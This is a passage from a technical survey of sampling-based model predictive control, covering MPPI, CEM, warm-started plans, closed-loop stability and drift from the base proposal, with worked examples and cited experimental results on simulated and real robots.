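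The result is "semi-global" because the radius is fixed first and the temperature is then chosen to suit it. A larger radius may need a lower temperature, and no single temperature is guaranteed to work for every starting point. Fiedler and Borghi illustrate this with a cost that has its global minimum at 0 and a worse local minimum at 3. With a sampling standard deviation of 0.35, a search that starts at 4 ends near 3 at each of the three temperatures they tried. With a standard deviation of 1, searches from the same start move toward 0.

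In principle, a low enough temperature would let the narrow search escape the local minimum too, but only with enough samples. With the centre at 3, a sample must fall below about 1.41 to have a lower cost than the local minimum. That is 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, and about one sample in 340,000 falls that low.

Fiedler and Borghi also give an upper bound on how many samples a finite batch needs. Even for linear machines with quadratic costs, it grows very quickly with the length of the plan. For a plan with two controls at each of 100 steps, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰. A planner may need far fewer samples than the bound, but the theorem doesn't explain why 1,200 are enough to drive a car round a dirt track.

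The theorem also applies to a cost that stays the same from one update to the next, but a moving car has a new cost function at every time step.

### When the best plan moves

To apply the quadratic formula to a moving target, suppose that the best plan moves d degrees away from the shifted plan at each time step. Each update removes part of the gap, and the next time step adds d. These effects balance when the gap is d/s. If d is half a degree, the plan trails the optimum by half a degree when s = 1 and by 5 degrees when s = 0.1. A planner that takes partial steps can therefore follow a moving optimum, but with a lag that depends on how much of the movement the shift anticipated.

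In *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019) build a general account of planning on this idea. They treat the controller as the learner in online learning, a branch of optimization in which a learner makes a decision in each round before seeing its cost. Here each round is a time step and the decision is the carried plan. The new state the car reaches fixes the cost function for the round, and the learner is scored on the carried plan before updating it. It then improves the plan, executes the first action and shifts the rest.

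The shifted plan is a forecast of the next round's best plan, based on the present one. If the model is accurate and the planner has nearly solved the present problem, only new information, such as a gust of wind or new road at the edge of the horizon, should make the forecast wrong.

The learning algorithm that fits this description is dynamic mirror descent, which Hall and Willett (2013), in *Online Convex Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, developed for streams of data such as video. Each round has two parts:

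θₜ = the θ that minimizes γ⟨gₜ, θ⟩ + D(θ ‖ θ̃ₜ)

θ̃ₜ₊₁ = Φ(θₜ)

In the first line, θ̃ₜ holds the parameters of the carried proposal and gₜ is the gradient of the cost there. The learner changes the parameters to reduce the cost, with a penalty on their distance D from the carried proposal, and the step size γ sets the trade-off between the two. The second line applies the forecast Φ, which in a controller is the shift.

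Wagener and colleagues show that MPPI and CEM are both special cases. For Gaussian proposals, with KL divergence as the measure of distance, the first line reduces to

new centre = (1 − γ) × carried centre + γ × weighted average.

Setting γ = 1 and using exponential weights gives MPPI. Replacing the exponential weights with equal weights for the elites, and updating the spread in the same way as the centre, gives CEM. Blending the old mean into the new one, the standard remedy for small elite sets in CEM, means setting γ below one. For MPPI, γ plays the same role as Fazlyab and colleagues' η, so both theories give the same adjustable planner.

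### Dynamic regret

Online learning measures performance by regret, the learner's total cost minus the total cost of some better sequence of decisions. In dynamic regret, that better sequence is the best plan for each round:

regret = Σ [cost of the carried plan at step t − cost of the best plan at step t].

Hall and Willett prove that, over T rounds, regret is at most a constant times

√T × (1 + Σ |next optimum − shifted current optimum|).

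The sum measures how badly the forecast fits. Without a shift, it would contain the whole movement of the optimum. Suppose the best steering plan is (2, 4, 5, 6) at one time step and (4, 5, 6, 6) at the next. An unshifted plan is at a distance of 2.4 from the new optimum. Shifting it and repeating the last action gives exactly the new optimum, so this step adds nothing to the sum. Shifting it and filling with zero gives a distance of 6, which is worse than not shifting at all. (The measure treats all four actions alike, although an error in the last one matters least for now.)

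The proof requires convex costs (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and step sizes that either shrink over time or, for a long run, are small from the start. MPPI on a race track has neither. The theorem also requires that the shift never push two plans further apart, because otherwise repeated shifting could magnify an early mistake. Filling with zero meets this requirement under ordinary distance. Repeating the last action, which forecasts a steady bend better, doesn't meet it, because two plans that differ by 2 degrees in only their last action will differ by 2 degrees in each of their last two actions after the shift.

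The bound is also of little use when the forecast is slightly wrong at every step, because the sum then grows in proportion to T and the bound grows faster than the regret can. It is most informative when forecast errors are rare or shrink toward zero.

Wagener and colleagues add a more basic warning that low regret need not produce good control, because it means only that each carried plan is nearly the best one by the planner's own objective. A car with a half-second horizon could drive all the way to a blocked road with almost no regret, because each plan was close to the best half-second plan. An inaccurate model has a similar effect. Regret is also measured only from the states the car has reached, so a car that has taken a wrong turn still has low regret if it then drives efficiently down the wrong road.

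### Experiments with the step size

If MPPI is one setting of an adjustable method, other settings may work better. Wagener and colleagues tested this first on cartpole, a simulated cart that must move back and forth to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced. They gave the planner a model with the wrong pole length and varied the step size, the number of samples and the objective.

When the cart's controls were continuous, the number of samples mattered a good deal with MPPI's exponential weights or CEM's threshold, and more samples allowed larger steps. At 1,000 samples, step sizes above one brought significant gains over a wide range of temperatures and elite thresholds. A step size above one moves the plan past the weighted average, which makes sense if each ordinary update closes only a small part of the gap. When the planner minimized the plain average cost instead, a step size of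 0.01 worked well and the number of samples made little difference. (Step sizes for different objectives aren't comparable, since the slopes have different scales.) With discrete controls, the number of samples had little effect at most of the step sizes tested.

In simulations of the dirt-track car, smaller steps helped when samples were scarce. With a well-chosen step size, 192 samples gave lap times within a couple of seconds of those from 3,840 samples and a step size of one. A small step keeps part of the old centre, so the plan blends the results of several batches of samples and some of their random errors cancel.

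On the real car, this appeared only at the higher target speed. At a target of 9 m/s with 64 samples, the average lap took between 33.6 and 33.8 seconds at all three step sizes tested. With 1,920 samples, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.6 slowed the average lap from 31.8 to 32.8 seconds. At a target of 11 m/s with 64 samples, the average lap took 31.1 seconds with a step size of 1 and 30.3 seconds with 0.6. That difference is only slightly larger than the spread of the lap times, but the driving differed more clearly. With a step size of 1, the car often wobbled, turned around once and crashed in one trial, while with 0.6 it drove smoothly.

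These results suggest that the best step size depends on how many samples the planner has and how noisy they are. The planner can benefit from a larger step when samples are plentiful and each update is small, but when samples are few and noisy, it can benefit from taking a smaller step and leaving the remaining improvement to later updates.

### How many rollouts bear on one action

Williams and colleagues' car replanned 40 times per second, and each 2.5-second plan contained 100 actions, so an action could go through 100 updates before the car executed it. Each update used 1,200 rollouts, so up to 120,000 rollouts could influence a single action.

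The planner runs only 1,200 rollouts per time step, because each rollout helps revise all 100 actions at once. Running 120,000 rollouts per time step would take 480 million model calls per second, a hundred times what the car's graphics processor handled.

However, the action reflects less evidence than the figure of 120,000 rollouts suggests. Old batches affect the plan only through the centre they left behind, and each later update shrinks that influence by the same factor as it shrinks an error. In a direction where s = 1, the last seven batches (8,400 rollouts) determine about 99% of the result. Where s = 0.1, it takes the last 49 batches (58,800 rollouts). Early updates also tend to change the action less, because it is then near the end of the plan, where actions affect the cost only weakly. Within each batch, a few samples may carry most of the weight.

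### Updates within a step and across steps

A planner with enough time could make several updates before each action. All of them would move the plan toward the same optimum, because the state and the cost stay fixed until the machine moves. Fazlyab and colleagues tried this with a simulated car that drives among obstacles at constant speed and can only steer. They used 1,024 samples per update and averaged the results over three runs.

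| Updates per time step | Average cost | Run time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MPPI) | 26.14 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 23.98 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 23.85 | 47.8 |

Five updates gave nearly all the improvement, at about twice the run time. Log-MPPI, a variant that draws its noise from a different distribution, reached an average cost of 24.3 with a single update and a run time of 17.1 seconds. So at least on this task, better-placed samples could replace most of the extra updates.

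Updates spread over time have a different advantage, because each one starts from a newly measured state. Suppose the optimum moves away from the forecast by one degree per time step, and each update halves the gap. If the planner makes five updates at the start of each step, the gap falls to about 0.03 degrees, then grows to 1.03 by the next step. If the controller runs five times as often, with one update each time, the optimum moves 0.2 degrees between updates and the gap stays between 0.2 and 0.4 degrees. Both versions use the same number of rollouts, but the second is closer to the optimum on average. This assumes that the sensors and motors can keep up and that the shorter time step leaves s unchanged.

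In that example, the optimum moves independently of the planner. On a real machine, the planner also moves it, because every executed action changes the state from which the next search begins. An error in the carried plan can push the machine into a state that makes the next error larger. Honda points out that proofs that the search converges don't establish that the machine and its planner are stable together.

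## The carried plan as the controller's memory

An exact receding-horizon controller chooses its action from the current state alone. If a car twice reaches the same point on the road with the same speed and heading, the best plan is the same both times, and so is the steering. A warm-started planner can steer differently, even if it draws the same random numbers. It may arrive once with a plan that steers left and once with a plan that steers right, and a single update removes only part of the difference. Predicting the car's next move therefore requires both its state x and the carried plan μ, so the full state of the loop is the pair (x, μ).

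The machine and the carried plan can be unstable together even if the exact plan would keep the machine upright and repeated updates would reach that plan with the machine's state held fixed.

### Solvers that stop early

Control engineers met this problem earlier with solvers that improve a plan using derivatives instead of samples. In *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019) studied controllers that run a fixed number ℓ of solver iterations at each time step, starting from the previous step's unfinished solution. In their equations, the solver starts from the old solution without shifting it. They treated the solver as a second dynamical system, connected to the machine in a loop.

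Let eₖ be the distance between the solver's estimate and the exact solution for the current state. Near the solution, they show that

eₖ₊₁ ≤ a(ℓ) eₖ + θ(ℓ) |xₖ₊₁ − xₖ|.

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the error that the machine's movement adds. Both coefficients shrink toward zero as ℓ grows. The solver's error in turn disturbs the machine. If every pass around this feedback loop reduces the error, the machine and the solver settle together.

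Some finite number of iterations per step is therefore enough if the exact controller tolerates small disturbances, the solution varies smoothly with the state and the first estimate is good enough. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for that number. *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues, 2020) derives a computable bound for linear machines with limited inputs. The bound was between 4 and 10 iterations for a machine that is stable without control, but 3,000 to 4,000 at many settings for an inverted pendulum, even with an accelerated solver.

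A shorter horizon can make the loop easier to stabilize. The cost function of a long plan for an unstable machine is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows a gradient solver. With a shorter horizon, however, the exact controller works from fewer starting states.

In *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics*, Zanelli, Tran-Dinh and Diehl (2020) achieved stability by shortening the time step instead of adding iterations. The solution then moves less between updates, as in the earlier example of a controller that ran five times as often. They prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a swing with friction. Their function adds a measure of the machine's distance from its target to a multiple of the solver's error.

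A small example shows why the sum is necessary. Let v measure the machine's distance from the target and e the error in the plan, and suppose that in the worst case their next values are 0.5v + 0.1e and 0.2v + 0.4e, respectively. If the machine starts on target with a bad plan, so that v = 0 and e = 1, the plan pushes it off target and v rises to 0.1. Judged by v alone, the controller seems to be making things worse, but v + 1.25e falls from 1.25 to 0.6, and then to about 0.32.

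Both theories assume that each iteration removes a definite fraction of the error. In MPPI, the exploration covariance and the temperature determine that fraction, and an engineer can easily choose values that make it close to zero.

### The closed loop of MPPI

In November 2026, Ito and colleagues analyzed that case for a linear machine, x′ = Ax + Bu, with a quadratic cost and unlimited samples. The planner makes one update per time step, then shifts the plan and fills the last place with zero. The cost includes a terminal term from the Riccati equation, which equals the cost of controlling the machine optimally forever after the horizon ends. With this term, the exact controller for every horizon is the linear quadratic regulator u = −Kx, which always stabilizes the machine. Neither a short horizon nor sampling noise can therefore cause instability in this analysis.

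The exact plan is −Fx for a fixed matrix F, and one MPPI update moves the carried plan part of the way toward it, leaving a share Γ of the gap. Write Λ = (I − Γ)F, let E₀ pick out the first action of a plan, and let S be the shift. The loop is then

xₜ₊₁ = (A − BE₀Λ) xₜ + BE₀Γ μₜ

μₜ₊₁ = −SΛ xₜ + SΓ μₜ.

The four coefficients form the closed-loop matrix. Its top row describes how the machine responds to its present state and the old plan, and its bottom row describes how the two combine into the next carried plan. The matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which deviations eventually grow or shrink at each step, so the loop is stable if the spectral radius is below one.

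In the limit of zero exploration, the planner replays its old plan regardless of the measured state. Each shift adds a zero at the end, so after H steps the plan is all zeros and the machine runs without control. An unstable machine then diverges. As exploration goes to infinity, MPPI becomes the exact regulator.

The spectral radius changes continuously between these limits. For an exponentially unstable machine, it starts above one and ends below one, so the loop is unstable when exploration is low enough and stable when it is high enough. The theorem doesn't rule out a loop that gains stability, loses it and gains it again as exploration increases. For a machine that is stable without control, the loop is stable at both limits, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is stable between them.

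Extra samples can't remove this instability. They bring each update closer to the value it would have with unlimited samples, but below the threshold even that value is too small a correction to stabilize the loop.

### A two-step example

The effect appears in about the smallest example in which the controller has a memory. The system is x′ = 1.2x + u, whose deviations grow by 20% per step without control. The controller has unit costs on x² and u², a two-step horizon, a temperature of 2, and the same noise variance σ² for both actions.

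The Riccati equation gives a terminal cost of 1.952x². The exact regulator is u = −0.794x, which multiplies the deviation by 0.406 at each step. The curvature matrix of the cost, M, has 4.81 and 2.95 on its diagonal and 2.34 off the diagonal. Since 2/λ = 1, the surviving share is Γ = (I + σ²M)⁻¹.

After each shift the second action of the carried plan is zero, so the whole memory is one number, the carried first action m. At a variance of 0.1, the loop is

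x′ = 0.917x + 0.695m

m′ = −0.166x − 0.126m.

One eigenvalue is zero, so the other equals the sum of the diagonal coefficients, 0.9175 − 0.1257, or about 0.792. The same calculation at other variances gives the middle column below. The last column is for a planner that discards its plan and starts from zero at each step.

| Variance σ² | Growth factor with the carried plan | Growth factor with a fresh start from zero |
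|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.135 | 1.157 |
| 0.05 | 0.942 | 1.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.409 | 0.543 |

With the carried plan, the loop becomes stable once the variance exceeds about 0.036. Starting from x = 1 with an empty plan, the deviation after ten steps is about 3.6 at a variance of 0.01 and about 0.11 at a variance of 0.1.

The fresh-start planner needs a variance of about 0.060 to stabilize the machine, so the carried plan helps here. At a variance of 0.1, the carried action is −0.18 times the new state, because the planner chose it one step earlier to push that same state back toward zero. The next update adds to this push, whereas a fresh start discards it. At a variance of 0.05, the machine is stable with the carried plan but not with a fresh start.

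The warm start is therefore not the cause of the instability, since a planner that barely updates cannot stabilize this machine from either starting point. The example also favors memory, because its model is perfect. If a gust reversed the sign of x between steps, the carried action would push the wrong way until later updates corrected it.

Making several updates at each step, each centred on the result of the one before, lowers the growth factor, as the theory of early-stopped solvers would predict. At a variance of 0.01, the growth factor is 1.02 with three updates per step and 0.97 with four. A single update with four times as many samples leaves it at 1.135.

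### Stability against effective sample size

Exploring more is the obvious remedy, but wider sampling leaves fewer samples with significant weight. Ito and colleagues give an upper bound on the effective fraction of a batch in the same linear setting. If one update closes a fraction κ of the gap in a given direction, that direction contributes a factor of √(1 − κ²), and the bound is the product of these factors over all directions.

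A direction contributes a factor of 0.87 if the update closes half the gap in it, and 0.44 if the update closes nine tenths. With ten such directions, the ceiling is 24% in the first case and 0.02% in the second. The planner reaches the ceiling only when the carried plan is already exact.

Changing the temperature does not avoid this, because stability and the ceiling both depend on the ratio of the covariance to the temperature. At a fixed feedback strength, the ceiling therefore stays the same. Raising the covariance and the temperature together does reduce the extra loss that a wrong carried plan causes.

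How much this matters depends on the machine. The two-step example leaves plenty of room, with a ceiling of 98% at the stability threshold and 41% at a variance of 1. Ito and colleagues computed the ceiling for several other machines with one input and a horizon of ten, also at the stability threshold, which engineers would avoid in practice. With one unstable direction, the ceiling fell only from 0.996 to 0.745 as the growth factor rose from 1.1 to 3. With two unstable directions that grow by factors of 1.5 and 3, it was 0.0004, so about 2,500 samples would be equivalent to one.

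A likely reason is that equal noise in every direction works poorly for such a machine. The planner needs enough noise to get sufficient feedback in the directions where the cost is flatter, but that much noise in the steep directions eliminates almost every sample.

### The pendulum and the quadruped

To test the threshold, Ito and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole. The controller acted every 0.02 seconds, with a horizon of 20 steps and a temperature of 1. Near the upright position, the unstable part of the motion grows by about 8% per step. The linear theory predicts a threshold variance of 0.033.

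They then ran the full nonlinear model for 1,000 steps from a lean of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, and counted a run as a failure if the pole passed horizontal. All ten runs failed at variances of 0.032 and below, and none failed at 0.1 and above. This held with 64, 256 and 1,024 samples, so sampling error is unlikely to be the cause. The ceiling on the effective fraction doesn't fall below one half until the variance reaches 2.0, so the workable range for this machine is wide.

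They also tried CoVO-MPC, the MPPI variant from Yi and colleagues, which samples more widely where the cost is flat and more narrowly where it is steep. This increased the effective sample size but also raised the predicted threshold tenfold, to 0.33. In the nonlinear runs with 256 samples, CoVO-MPC failed at variances up to 0.32.

The quadruped results fit the account of weak feedback, but they show a sluggish controller more than an unstable one. A simulated Unitree Go2 had 12 seconds to walk forward at 0.5 m/s, with 1,024 samples per step and five runs at each setting. With the terminal cost included, the robot walked steadily under ordinary MPPI and CoVO-MPC only at variances of 1 or more. At 0.1 and below, it fell in one run and stood still in the others. Every run began with an empty plan, and a standing Go2 is almost neutrally stable, with a growth factor of 1.0013 per step, so a planner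 that nearly repeats the empty plan will leave the robot standing.

The terminal cost also made sampling harder. At a variance of 0.1, it reduced MPPI's effective fraction from 0.63 to 0.012. But without it, the robot pitched forward by 22 degrees even at a variance of 1.

### Calculating the first actions

Ito and colleagues propose a hybrid called Stabilizing Subspace MPPI (SS-MPPI). It samples the later actions of each candidate as usual, then calculates the first few actions that go best with them. For nonlinear machines, the calculation is one step of the Gauss–Newton method, which uses derivatives of the predicted costs. The calculated actions get the strongest possible feedback and no longer reduce the effective sample size.

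The method calculates the first actions of the plan and samples the rest, because a shift only moves actions toward the front. Calculated actions from an old plan therefore never enter the sampled part of the next one. The method calculates the smallest number of first actions that makes the linearized loop stable.

Calculating the control only in the directions where the cost is steepest can fail instead of helping. For example, one of two independent state variables might grow by a factor of 1.2 per step while the other halves by itself. If the designer penalizes the second much more heavily, the cost is steepest in that direction, so the controller acts only on the second variable and the first keeps growing.

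In the two-step example, calculating the first action and leaving the second at zero gives a growth factor of 0.25 without exploration. One calculated action was also enough for the pendulum, and SS-MPPI with 256 samples did not fail at any variance tested. The Go2 needed two calculated actions, because calculating only the first gave a growth factor of 1.027, which is worse than applying no control.

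| Go2, variance 1 | Distance, 1,024 samples | Largest pitch | Distance, 16 samples | Largest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with terminal cost | 3.85 m | 4.7° | 2.56 m | 10.4° |
| CoVO-MPC | 4.01 m | 3.5° | 2.56 m | 9.3° |
| SS-MPPI | 4.68 m | 2.2° | 4.77 m | 5.0° |

Sampling still has some benefit. The robot covered 3.45 m when the controller calculated all ten actions and sampled none, and 2.54 m when the controller calculated two and left the other eight without exploration.

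The 16-sample figure understates SS-MPPI's computation, because estimating the derivatives took another 241 rollouts per step. Each step took 29 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 14 for MPPI, and the robot needed an action every 20 milliseconds. The simulator waited for each action, but on a real robot with that hardware SS-MPPI would have missed the deadline. SS-MPPI also loses some of MPPI's advantage, because finite differences can be misleading where the cost function jumps. The stability proof for nonlinear systems applies only near an equilibrium, with unlimited samples and little exploration, and a walking robot has no fixed equilibrium.

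### Guarantees with a finite number of samples

Several results from 2026 drop the assumption of unlimited samples, but they simplify the carried plan or leave it out. In *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, Yoon and Kim (2026) consider linear systems with quadratic costs, the Riccati terminal cost and random disturbances. They treat MPPI as the exact regulator plus an error with two parts. The first comes from sampling and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The second is a pull toward the carried plan. This pull remains with unlimited samples but disappears as the temperature goes to zero.

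The model includes a warm start, in which the planner shifts its plan and, if necessary, clips it to a bounded set. The proof allows for the worst plan in that set rather than tracking how the plan changes from step to step, which makes the guarantee simpler and more conservative. If the temperature is low enough and there are enough samples, the machine's expected deviation shrinks to a small residual level. The guarantee covers a finite period and holds with high probability, because Gaussian disturbances will eventually push any machine out of any fixed region.

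The theorem's condition on the pull toward the carried plan is conservative. In the two-step example, it holds only for variances above about 0.43, twelve times the actual threshold. Below 0.43 the theorem doesn't apply, so it can't distinguish a loop that is merely slow from one that diverges. Yoon and Kim remark that shrinking the covariance won't bring MPPI closer to the regulator, but they don't ask whether doing so can destabilize the machine.

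Their simulations used a point mass that the controller pushes back to the origin. Their threshold, which uses a constant they calibrated for this system, came to 153 samples, but the loop was unstable with 10 or 20 samples and began to settle reliably at about 30. This failure differs from the pendulum's because more samples cured it. Without control, a point mass drifts but doesn't diverge exponentially, so the instability theorem for small exploration doesn't apply.

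Effective sample size is an imperfect guide to how well a controller performs. In the same simulations, with 500 samples, the average effective fraction was about 0.003, or one and a half samples, yet the mass still settled near the origin. A low effective sample size makes the controls noisy, but some machines tolerate a lot of noise.

For nonlinear machines, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, assume that there is an exact controller that stabilizes the machine with some margin. MPPI inherits this stability if its approximation error grows slowly enough with the state. They call this an inheritance theorem, and the engineer must still find the stabilizing controller. Ito and colleagues point out that, as in the linear case, the proof treats the warm-started update as a perturbation of a stable controller,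 and a small covariance appears in the proof only as a bias.

In *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) allow a much wider range of costs, including ones with kinks and several local minima, but their planner has no memory because it draws its samples at every step from a distribution that the user fixes in advance. They assume bounded inputs, a single best plan for each state, and some chance of sampling near that plan in every state. They also assume that the cost changes at a bounded rate, which excludes jumps.

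Their conclusion, called practical recurrence, is that from any bounded set of starting states, the machine reaches a small region around its target within a finite time, with a probability as close to one as the designer wishes. A bad batch of samples can always push it out again. The designer must choose a long enough horizon, then a low enough temperature, and then enough samples for that temperature. In the general form of their bound, the number of samples grows as exp(C²/λ²), where C is the largest possible cost of a plan and λ is the temperature. If C is five times λ, that factor is about 70 billion.

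They tested the planner on a simulated four-link arm, where samples centred on the best plan consistently gave smaller errors than the same number centred on zero. This suggests why a good carried plan helps, but the theorem doesn't extend to a planner that carries one, because its sampling distribution would then depend on everything the machine had done before. None of these proofs includes the carried plan as a state of the loop for ordinary warm-started MPPI with a finite batch and a nonlinear machine.

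## How far the plan can move from the base proposal

A stable controller can still settle on a plan that the base proposal would almost never produce. Each update may move the plan only slightly, but the next update starts where the last one ended. Whether these moves can add up depends mainly on the reference used in the planner's objective. The objective penalizes the plan's full distance from the base proposal at every step if the reference is fixed, but only its distance from the carried plan if the reference moves.

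### Correcting for where the samples come from

Williams and colleagues derive MPPI from a target distribution over plans,

q\*(U) = p(U) exp(−J(U)/λ) / Z,

where p is the density of the base proposal. This solves the earlier trade-off between average cost and KL divergence, with the base proposal as the reference. J counts only the predicted states here, because the divergence from p already acts as a charge for control effort. The new plan should be the mean of q\*.

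The planner can't sample from q\* directly, and sampling from p is wasteful when p rarely produces good plans. It therefore samples around the carried plan μ and corrects the weights. If q is the density of N(μ, Σ), the corrected weight is exp(−J(U)/λ) multiplied by p(U)/q(U). For a base proposal centred on zero, this gives

w(U) ∝ exp(−[J(U) + λ μᵀΣ⁻¹U] / λ).

The planner draws more samples far out in the direction of the carried plan than the base proposal would. The extra term corrects for this by raising the effective cost of those samples, which reduces their weight.

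With unlimited samples, the weighted average is the integral of q(U) × [q\*(U)/q(U)] × U. The density q cancels, which leaves the mean of q\*. The carried plan therefore affects how many samples the planner needs, but not the exact answer.

If the planner leaves out the correction and weights its samples by exp(−J/λ) alone, its target becomes q(U) exp(−J(U)/λ) / Z, and the carried plan replaces the base proposal as the reference.

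Williams and colleagues connect these two cases with a parameter α, which places the centre of the reference at αμ. At α = 0 the reference is zero control, and at α = 1 it is the current plan. The weight becomes

w(U) ∝ exp(−[J(U) + γ μᵀΣ⁻¹U] / λ), with γ = λ(1 − α).

They introduced α because λ otherwise sets both the sharpness of the weights and the price of control effort, and they wanted to tune the two separately. They also point out that α = 1 amounts to a cost on changing the previous plan, which helps to produce smooth motion. (Their algorithm listing reuses the letter α for an unrelated setting, which governs the small share of samples drawn around zero.)

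### A single action with cost (u − 10)²

The difference shows up in a plan with only one action. Suppose the cost is (u − 10)² in every round, the base proposal is N(0, 1) and the temperature is 2. The best action is then ten standard deviations from the centre of the base proposal.

With a fixed reference, the target is proportional to exp(−u²/2) × exp(−(u − 10)²/2), a Gaussian centred on 5. Suppose the carried plan is 8. The corrected weights are proportional to exp(−(u − 10)²/2 − 8u), so they peak at 2 instead of 10. The samples lie around 8, so the weighted average falls halfway between 8 and 2, at 5. If the carried plan is 5, the corrected weights peak at 5 and the plan stays there.

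With a moving reference, the weights always peak at 10. Each update goes halfway to 10, first from 0 to 5, then from 5 to 7.5, and so on.

| Round | Fixed reference | Nats from base | Moving reference | Nats from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 38.3 |
| Limit | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 50 |

With a moving reference, the plan can end up much further from the base proposal than the sum of the separate steps suggests, because the divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread grows with the square of the distance between their means. Steps of 12.5 nats, 3.1, 0.8 and so on add up to about 16.7 nats, but the plan ends up 50 nats from the base proposal. Similarly, ten steps of one standard deviation are half a nat each, or 5 nats in total, but if they all go in the same direction, the plan also ends up 50 nats away.

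Intermediate values of α give intermediate resting points. In this example the plan settles at 10/(2 − α), which is 6.7 for α = 0.5 and 9.1 for α = 0.9. With a fixed reference and temperature γ, the plan would settle at the same point. So γ, rather than λ alone, determines how far from zero the plan settles.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps

With a fixed reference, a limit on drift follows from the definition of the target. Taking the logarithm of q\*/p and averaging over q\* gives an identity that Williams and colleagues use in their own derivation:

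KL(q\* ‖ p) = −(average J under q\*)/λ − log Z.

Z is the average of exp(−J/λ) under p. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives −log Z ≤ (average J under p)/λ. Therefore

KL(q\* ‖ p) ≤ (average J under p − average J under q\*) / λ.

The target's divergence from the base proposal, in nats, is at most the reduction in average cost divided by λ. In the example, the average cost is 101 under the base proposal and 25.5 under the target, so the bound is 75.5/λ = 37.75 nats. The actual divergence is 12.6 nats. The planner's next proposal is a Gaussian with the target's mean and the base proposal's spread. Its divergence from the base proposal is never larger than the target's, and in the example it is 12.5 nats.

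The bound doesn't depend on the number of time steps, because it applies separately at each step, using the cost function for the machine's current state. If every plan costs between 0 and C, the result of the exact update is always at most C/λ nats from the base proposal.

The plan can still move a long way from the base proposal. At a temperature of 0.2, the fixed reference in the example settles at 9.1 instead of 5, about 41 nats from the base proposal. The limit also loosens when the machine is in trouble, such as when a car is heading for a wall, because leaving the base proposal then brings a large improvement.

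For α between 0 and 1, a similar argument bounds the drift at C/(λ(1 − α)²) nats if the shift never lengthens the plan. At α = 0.9, this bound is a hundred times its value at α = 0. At α = 1, the bound is infinite, and the argument limits only the change in each update.

However, a moving reference doesn't by itself push the plan outward. If the best plan is close to zero, the carried plan will settle there. But if, for example, the cost keeps falling as the car goes faster, only the cost function or the motor's limits can stop the throttle plan from rising.

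### What planners use in practice

Honda writes that the prior is typically the previous time step's solution, which makes it a moving reference, and gives MPPI in a form that weights samples by cost alone. Ito and colleagues found that weak exploration can destabilize a machine in this version. Lei and colleagues are an exception because they use a fixed prior.

Honda also describes the warm start as using the last posterior as the next prior, but ordinary MPPI carries over only the posterior's mean. Resetting the spread each round gives the old plan less influence than it would have in a proper Bayesian update, so the plan moves faster. If the planner in the example also carried over the narrower spread after each update, its centre would move to 5, 6.7 and 7.5 instead of 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Carrying over the whole distribution amounts to dividing the temperature by the number of rounds.

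Whether a planner has an anchor depends on its cost function as well as its weights. Adding u² to the example's cost moves the minimum from 10 to 5, and a moving reference then settles at 5, where the fixed reference did. Many practical costs contain a term like this. In the quadrotor experiment by Wang and colleagues, the cost penalizes thrust that differs from the thrust needed to hover. The term keeps a moving-reference planner from wandering too far, although the designer may have added it only to save energy.

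Im, Lim and Lee (2026), in *ProxPI*, compare a strict anchor with a soft one. Their base proposal comes from a trained policy, which suggests a plan Uₚ for the current state. In one controller, every batch of samples is centred on Uₚ and the weights depend on cost alone. They call this a "policy-centered warm-start", but it discards the carried plan at each step, so it is really a fresh start from the policy. ProxPI, their own method, samples around the carried plan and adds b‖U − Uₚ‖² to the cost, where b sets the strength of the anchor. If U\* is the best plan and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task cost, repeated updates settle at

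(H + 2bI)⁻¹ (HU\* + 2bUₚ).

This is a weighted average of the best plan and the policy's output. The derivation assumes that the policy's output and the cost stay fixed, but both change as the robot moves.

The tests of the controllers used five simulated robots whose policies did not suit the task. In three tasks, an obstacle that was absent from training blocked the way. In the other two, a quadruped trained to walk had to rear up on its hind legs, and a humanoid trained to walk had to hold a squat. A score of 1 means the robot reached its target and stayed there, and each score is an average over 50 runs.

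| Task | Ordinary MPPI | Fresh start from the policy | ProxPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot, obstacle | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.989 |
| Planar arm, obstacle | 0.984 | 0.000 | 0.983 |
| Seven-joint arm, obstacle | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| Quadruped, rearing | 0.759 | 0.000 | 0.895 |
| Humanoid, squatting | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.952 |

The zeros partly reflect the scoring, because any collision in the obstacle tasks scores zero, but the fresh start also did no better with larger batches. That agrees with the theory, since even with unlimited samples each update moves only part of the way from the policy to the best plan, and the next step discards that progress. Wider noise made the fresh start work on the planar arm, but only at extreme settings, and it didn't do so on the mobile robot or the seven-joint arm.

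A shortage of effective samples was not the whole explanation either. Im and colleagues also blended the policy's suggestion with a better plan from a larger search. When the bad policy made up 30% of the blend, the fresh-start controller failed all 50 runs on the planar arm, even though more than a quarter of each batch was still effective. At that setting, the carried plan had a lower cost than the blended suggestion at 71% of the planning steps.

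These tests are deliberately difficult for the policy. When the policy suited the task, all seven methods that used it scored between 0.985 and 0.994. A tight limit on how far the plan can move from the base proposal works only as well as that proposal. Even ProxPI's performance collapsed when Im and colleagues made its anchor too strong.

### What a finite batch can do

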